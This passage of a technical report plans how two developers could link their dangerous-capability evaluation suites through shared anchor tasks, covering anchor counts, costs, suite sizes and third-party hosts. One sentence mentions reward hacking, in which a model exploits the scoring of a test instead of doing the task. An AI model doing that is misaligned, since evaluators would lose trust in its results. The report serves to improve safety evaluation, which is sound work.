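Zhang and colleagues tested how well a statistical procedure can pick sound anchors when some of the candidates are faulty. They simulated 61 model configurations (16 AI models, most at several randomness settings) answering 315 prompts in ten languages, ten times each. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew which prompts were sound. The procedure chose the 40 prompts whose behaviour differed least between English and the other languages.

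The faults were split equally between the two directions, all went in one direction, or followed a pattern based on the team's real data, where 59 percent went one way. In the first two cases, each fault was 0.46 logits. The researchers ran every combination 300 times. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that were faulty.

| Faulty prompts among all 315 | Balanced faults | All in one direction | Realistic pattern |
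|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 33.8% | 17.3% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 60.4% | 27.0% |

The procedure worked well even when half the prompts were faulty, provided the faults cancelled out. When the faults all went in the same direction, it was hardly better than chance with 40 percent of prompts faulty and worse than chance with 50 percent. A plain average of the chosen anchors would then be off by about 0.16 and 0.28 logits, respectively, so even small faults could use up more than half of A and B's tolerance. Zhang and colleagues call the realistic results a check of self-consistency rather than independent validation, because the pattern came from estimates that already relied on their chosen anchors.

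A and B would probably do worse with such a procedure. It selected about one prompt in eight, but A and B can't safely discard most of their anchors. They also have far fewer models, and their groups are developers rather than languages.

A rule for dropping anchors can also be too strict. After excluding very easy and very hard prompts, Zhang and colleagues first tried a traditional method that removes prompts in repeated rounds until the remaining ones look stable. It left no anchors, because almost every prompt behaved differently in at least one of the ten languages.

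### Spare anchors

A and B should include spare anchors from the start, since adding replacements after seeing the results would give them another way to influence the link. If they need n usable anchors and expect to lose a fraction f, they should start with

N = n / (1 − f)

If one fifth of the anchors are lost, a study must start with 20 to keep 16 usable ones (16/0.8). The design with six anchors per domain and three common models would need to start with eight per domain, since 6/0.8 is 7.5, rounded up.

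The one-fifth loss is an assumption, because no study shows how often anchors fail in hazard suites. For comparison, native speakers found notable translation problems in 11 percent of the 945 translated prompts they checked for Zhang and colleagues.

Twenty anchors leave at least 16 only if no more than the expected four fail. If each anchor independently has a 20 percent chance of failing, this happens about 63 percent of the time. With 23 anchors, the chance of keeping at least 16 rises to 93 percent. Failures may also come in groups, since one broken environment can make four tasks unusable. The spares should therefore come from several environments, both developers and every difficulty band, so that losing a few doesn't leave a gap in the set.

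## Planning and costing an anchor set for suites of realistic size

For a release decision, A and B need 16 usable anchors in each domain if the interaction is 0.8 logits and the tolerance is ±0.5. Allowing for one faulty anchor in five, they should start with 20 per domain, or 40 for cyber and biology together. Those 40 anchors are 67 percent of A's 60 tasks and 80 percent of B's 50.

The current suites are too small for that many anchors. B has only 15 cyber tasks, so it would have to run at least five of A's as external anchors. A has exactly 20 biology tasks, and all of them would have to be anchors. A and B would have little room to choose anchors by difficulty or environment unless they wrote new tasks.

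The next table shows how the number changes with the interaction and the tolerance, again with four models a side and ten runs each. The last two columns cover both domains together.

| Interaction (logits) | Tolerance | Usable anchors per domain | To start with, one domain | To start with, both domains | Share of A's suite | Share of B's suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | ±1 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 17% | 20% |
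| 0.4 | ±0.5 | 9 | 12 | 24 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.8 | ±1 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 27% | 32% |
| 0.8 | ±0.5 | 16 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| 1.2 | ±0.5 | 28 | 35 | 70 | over 100% | over 100% |

Only the plan with 10 anchors comes close to the one-fifth rule, and it requires a small interaction and a tolerance of ±1 logit. That tolerance is too loose for a release decision but would suit the government institute's rough check described earlier. Linking biology alone to within half a logit would take 20 anchors, which is a third of A's suite and 40 percent of B's.

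### How large real suites are

It is hard to find out how many tasks developers' own hazard suites contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, that companies' model reports frequently omit basic details of method. They include the number of tasks in their checklist of details to report.

Outside evaluators publish more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested a Chinese model on two current cyber benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists them as CTF-Archive, with 285 hacking puzzles, and ExploitBench, with 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Cybench, the set of hacking competition challenges mentioned earlier, has 40 tasks, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. METR's suite, which covers software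 engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has 228 tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | One fifth of the suite | Twenty anchors as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | 285 | 57 | 7% |
| METR | 228 | 46 | 9% |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 8 | 49% |
| Cybench | 40 | 8 | 50% |

The one-fifth rule would require seven times as many anchors for CTF-Archive as for Cybench, although the size of a suite doesn't affect the linking error. Twenty anchors would be easy to find in the two large suites but would take up half of either small one. In addition, all of ExploitBench's tasks involve attacking the same piece of software. If their interactions have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example of a single simulated network, the 41 tasks provide only as much information as about two independent anchors.

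METR's suite looks large enough for any of these plans, but only five of its tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A danger threshold may well depend on tasks of that length. A random sample of 46 tasks would include about one of the five, and almost a third of samples would include none. Even if all five were anchors, a separate link for these long tasks would have a half-width of 1.14 logits. METR (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models can do almost all of it, and wants to add longer tasks.

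METR's latest revision of the suite also shows how much results can move even when two versions share many tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40, leaving about 115 with the same definition, half of the new suite (METR, 2026). The estimated length of task that GPT-5 could complete rose by 55 percent, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different mix of tasks and to noise in the runs. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer publicly available. If A and B change their suites without keeping anchors, they could likewise lose their older results.

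### What the runs would cost

Running eight models ten times on each of forty anchors takes 3,200 runs. If the anchors are internal, A and B would do many of those runs anyway when they test their models on their own suites.

The price of a run varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives a total of $40,000 for 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 each, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The Decoder reports that METR let AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on a long research task.

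Most hazard tasks that take several hours probably fall between the two. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at the limit of their ability (those they complete half the time) at about 3 percent of the cost of a person doing them. At The Decoder's rate of $150 an hour for human work, an eight-hour task would cost $1,200 for a person and about $36 for a model.

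| Kind of run | Price per run | 3,200 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $5,900 |
| Eight-hour task at 3 percent of human cost | $36 | $115,000 |
| Twenty-hour task at 3 percent of human cost | $90 | $288,000 |
| METR's spending limit for a research run | $10,000 | $32 million |

Token prices allow a rough check of the third row. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the model ten attempts at the 32-step network attack described earlier, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. At the prices CAISI (2026) lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an inexpensive model, 100 million tokens of input cost $1.45 if the provider has already stored all of it from earlier steps, and $174 if it is all new. An agent rereads its own history at every step, so most of its input is stored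 and the true cost is probably near the lower end.

Grading could cost as much as the runs. A program can check whether a model has broken into a simulated server, but an expert may have to read a written answer about laboratory work. There appears to be no public price for expert grading of hazard tasks. If an expert at $150 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of the 1,600 biology runs, grading takes 400 hours and costs $60,000, slightly more than the $57,600 for the runs at $36 each.

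Staff time may be a tighter limit than money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation of about 1,000 runs should take a day but usually takes one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring instead of doing the task. Each model from A and B would need 400 runs on the anchors.

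### Another anchor or another run

For a fixed total number of runs, A and B get a more precise link by adding anchors than by repeating each anchor more times. The next table is for one domain and an interaction of 0.8 logits.

| Usable anchors | Runs per model on each | Total runs | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 1,280 | ±0.49 |
| 16 | 20 | 2,560 | ±0.46 |
| 32 | 5 | 1,280 | ±0.37 |
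| 32 | 10 | 2,560 | ±0.33 |

Spreading the original 1,280 runs over 32 anchors reduces the half-width by a quarter and costs nothing extra in runs.

But someone has to build and check the additional anchors. Let F be the cost of preparing one anchor, and R the cost of running all eight models on it once. The number of runs per model that gives the most precise link for the money is

k = √( (2.0 / 0.64) × F / R )

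Here 2.0 is the run noise when each model runs the anchor once, and 0.64 is the variance of the interaction.

At $36 a run, R is $288. If an expert needs two weeks to build an anchor, at a cost of $12,000, the best number of runs is about 11, close to the ten assumed so far. If the task already exists and needs only a day of checking, at $1,200, the best number is about four. A larger interaction also makes it better to spend on more anchors than on more runs. If the interaction is 1.2 logits, the best number of runs for a $12,000 anchor falls from 11 to about eight.

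METR's results suggest that many extra runs would be wasted. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks should have been of medium difficulty for GPT-5, because they were close to the length it could complete half the time. Chance explains some of the pattern, but A and B can't find anchors of medium difficulty from human completion time alone. Trying the tasks on other companies' models first, as suggested earlier, would cost less than ten runs on an anchor that every model solves.

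### Choosing anchors by what they cost

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) considers each question's cost when selecting which to ask. It tests 65 language models on 109,564 questions from 27 datasets, a collection called WILD. With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty data tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions.

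The method uses 55 models' answers to estimate how hard each question is and which abilities it requires. It tests a new model one question at a time. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's abilities and picks the next question that should most improve its predictions. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other sets of questions with an average error below 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was still about 5 to 6 points, so the benefit of extra questions fell quickly.

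To save money, Krumdick and colleagues divide each question's expected information by the number of tokens it is likely to use. This cut the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000.

Sixteen is also the number of usable anchors A and B need in each domain, but the two figures come from different problems. Krumdick and colleagues place one new model on a scale already fixed using 55 other models, whereas A and B have no common scale until they run the anchors. WILD also consists of general benchmarks, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

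A and B could still use information per dollar to choose anchor tasks, as long as they apply it separately within each domain and task format. Otherwise it would favour short questions over long agent tasks, and the link would no longer represent the suites.

They could also save by stopping early. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) tests groups of four models on text generation and stops once the order of the models is clear. This used 32 percent fewer questions and cost 42 percent less than an adaptive test of fixed length. A and B could likewise stop adding anchors once the whole interval for B's model is on one side of the danger threshold. They would have to set the stopping rule beforehand and use a wider interval, because repeated checking makes a clear result more likely to occur by chance.

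### When two suites are almost one

With 40 anchors, A and B are close to having a common suite. All 15 of B's cyber tasks and all 20 of A's biology tasks would be anchors, so the two suites would contain only 75 different tasks, 40 in cyber and 35 in biology. Under the linking plan, A runs 60 tasks and B runs 55, including the five external anchors. If both ran all 75, the total would rise from 4,600 runs to 6,000, adding about $50,000 at $36 a run.

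With 30 percent more runs, every task would help to compare the developers. If a fifth of the tasks turned out faulty, the half-widths would be about 0.33 logits in cyber and 0.36 in biology, instead of 0.49 in each. Both developers could also read A's danger threshold directly from the same tasks, without assuming that a link holds for tasks only one of them has run.

The main objection to a common suite is secrecy. Each developer would have to show the other all of its tasks, including the biology tasks it may least want to share, and a single leak could spoil both companies' tests. The tests would also be less independent. If B's staff think of a form of attack that A's staff missed, separate suites give someone a chance to notice the gap.

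Costa found that the public record of AI progress already depends heavily on one source. Of the 71 quantitative results in his sample, 52 came from METR's programme, and he points out that they are not independent replications. If every developer used the same suite, an error in it would affect every release decision.

A and B could keep some independence by sharing a core of about 20 tasks per domain and adding tasks of their own. This is the same as the 40-anchor plan, except that the developers should present the results differently. They should compare models on the core and use their private tasks to look for dangers it does not cover.

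### Giving the core to a third party

A neutral organisation could hold the core and run it on both developers' models. Neither developer would see the other's tasks, and all the models would be tested with the same tools, token limits and graders. If the organisation wrote the tasks itself, it would also avoid most of the developers' home advantage. The core would then consist of external anchors, so A and B could leave their suites as they are.

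CAISI already does much of this. It fits a Rasch model (which it calls 1PL) to results from many AI models, with a separate fit for cyber. It uses the same agent software and token budgets for the models it compares. For the DeepSeek evaluation, it chose its overall set of benchmarks before seeing the results. For the GLM-5.2 report, it tested versions of leading American models with the system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals.

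The DeepSeek evaluation shows why the choice of tests matters. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. Each 400-point increase on that scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the gap is about 1.1 logits, more than twice A and B's tolerance.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a 95 percent interval of ±28 points, or 0.16 logits, which is far narrower than A and B could achieve with 40 anchors. That interval may be too narrow, because the usual calculation for a Rasch model assumes that no task favours one developer's models. If CAISI used that calculation, the interval leaves out the interaction between tasks and developers, the largest source of error in A and B's plan. The overall scale is also based on only 35 models for a large number of questions, which is one of the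 conditions that Jiang and colleagues warn about.

CAISI also uses its scale to estimate missing scores. It estimated V4 Pro's score on the full set of hacking puzzles from a subset of them, much as A would predict B's models' scores on tasks B has not run. For Kimi K3, another Chinese model, the joint British and American assessment calculated the overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone. The interval was wider than for other models, but it can't show how well Kimi K3 does at the parts of cyber that ExploitBench leaves out.

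CAISI's published tests offer much less for biology. Its private set of sensitive biology questions measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct. It therefore tests safeguards, so A and B can't use it to link their biological capability suites.

NIST has started another programme that might one day hold a common core. NIST (2026) describes the AI Technology Evaluation as a neutral host for tests on data that the public can't see. Organisations that contribute data learn how leading models perform on it, and companies that submit models learn how theirs compare with others. NIST eventually wants to include hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains, but the programme launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, and none of the tests measures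 dangerous capabilities.

The programme's rules would suit some hazard tasks better than others. NIST treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, so classified tasks, such as some on nuclear weapons, would need another host. It also publishes results by model name, which a developer might not want for a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons. NIST warns that results on its present tasks may not carry over to new ones, though some generalisation might be possible with many more tasks.

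An institute with CAISI's access and methods is therefore the better host for a cyber core today. For biology, A and B would probably have to commission new tasks or use fewer anchors with common models. With the eight anchors per domain and three common models suggested earlier, they would share only 16 tasks. Each common model would have to run all 94 different tasks in the two suites ten times, adding 2,820 runs in total, but openly available models are often cheap to run.

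### Claiming only a rough comparison

A and B may decide that none of this is worth the effort. They could then publish their own results and say that comparisons between the two sets are accurate only to within about a logit. With 16 initial anchors, that would take 1,280 runs and cost about $46,000 at $36 a run.

Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, such a report should give the number of tasks, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the scoring method, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and the results that would change the developer's conclusion. If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer should give them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so two reports that follow it fully may describe suites of very different difficulty.

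For cyber tasks, a common difficulty rating could narrow that gap without any shared tasks. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the security company Irregular, describes a system that rates simulated attacks by how hard they would be for a person, usually from 0 to 10. Raters score each step of an attack for up to five skills, such as finding vulnerabilities or avoiding detection. The hardest skill largely determines the step's combined score. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for developing an exploit and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2. Planning across the whole attack can raise its final score by up to two points.

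If A's models often complete attacks rated 7 and B's rarely complete attacks rated 5, A's are probably more capable. Finer comparisons would be risky, because the scale measures difficulty for people and Irregular calls it subjective. An attack that is hard for people may be easy for an AI model, and two teams of raters may give the same attack different scores. A and B could reduce this disagreement by having both teams rate a few of the same attacks. They would again have to decide how many of these anchors the raters need.
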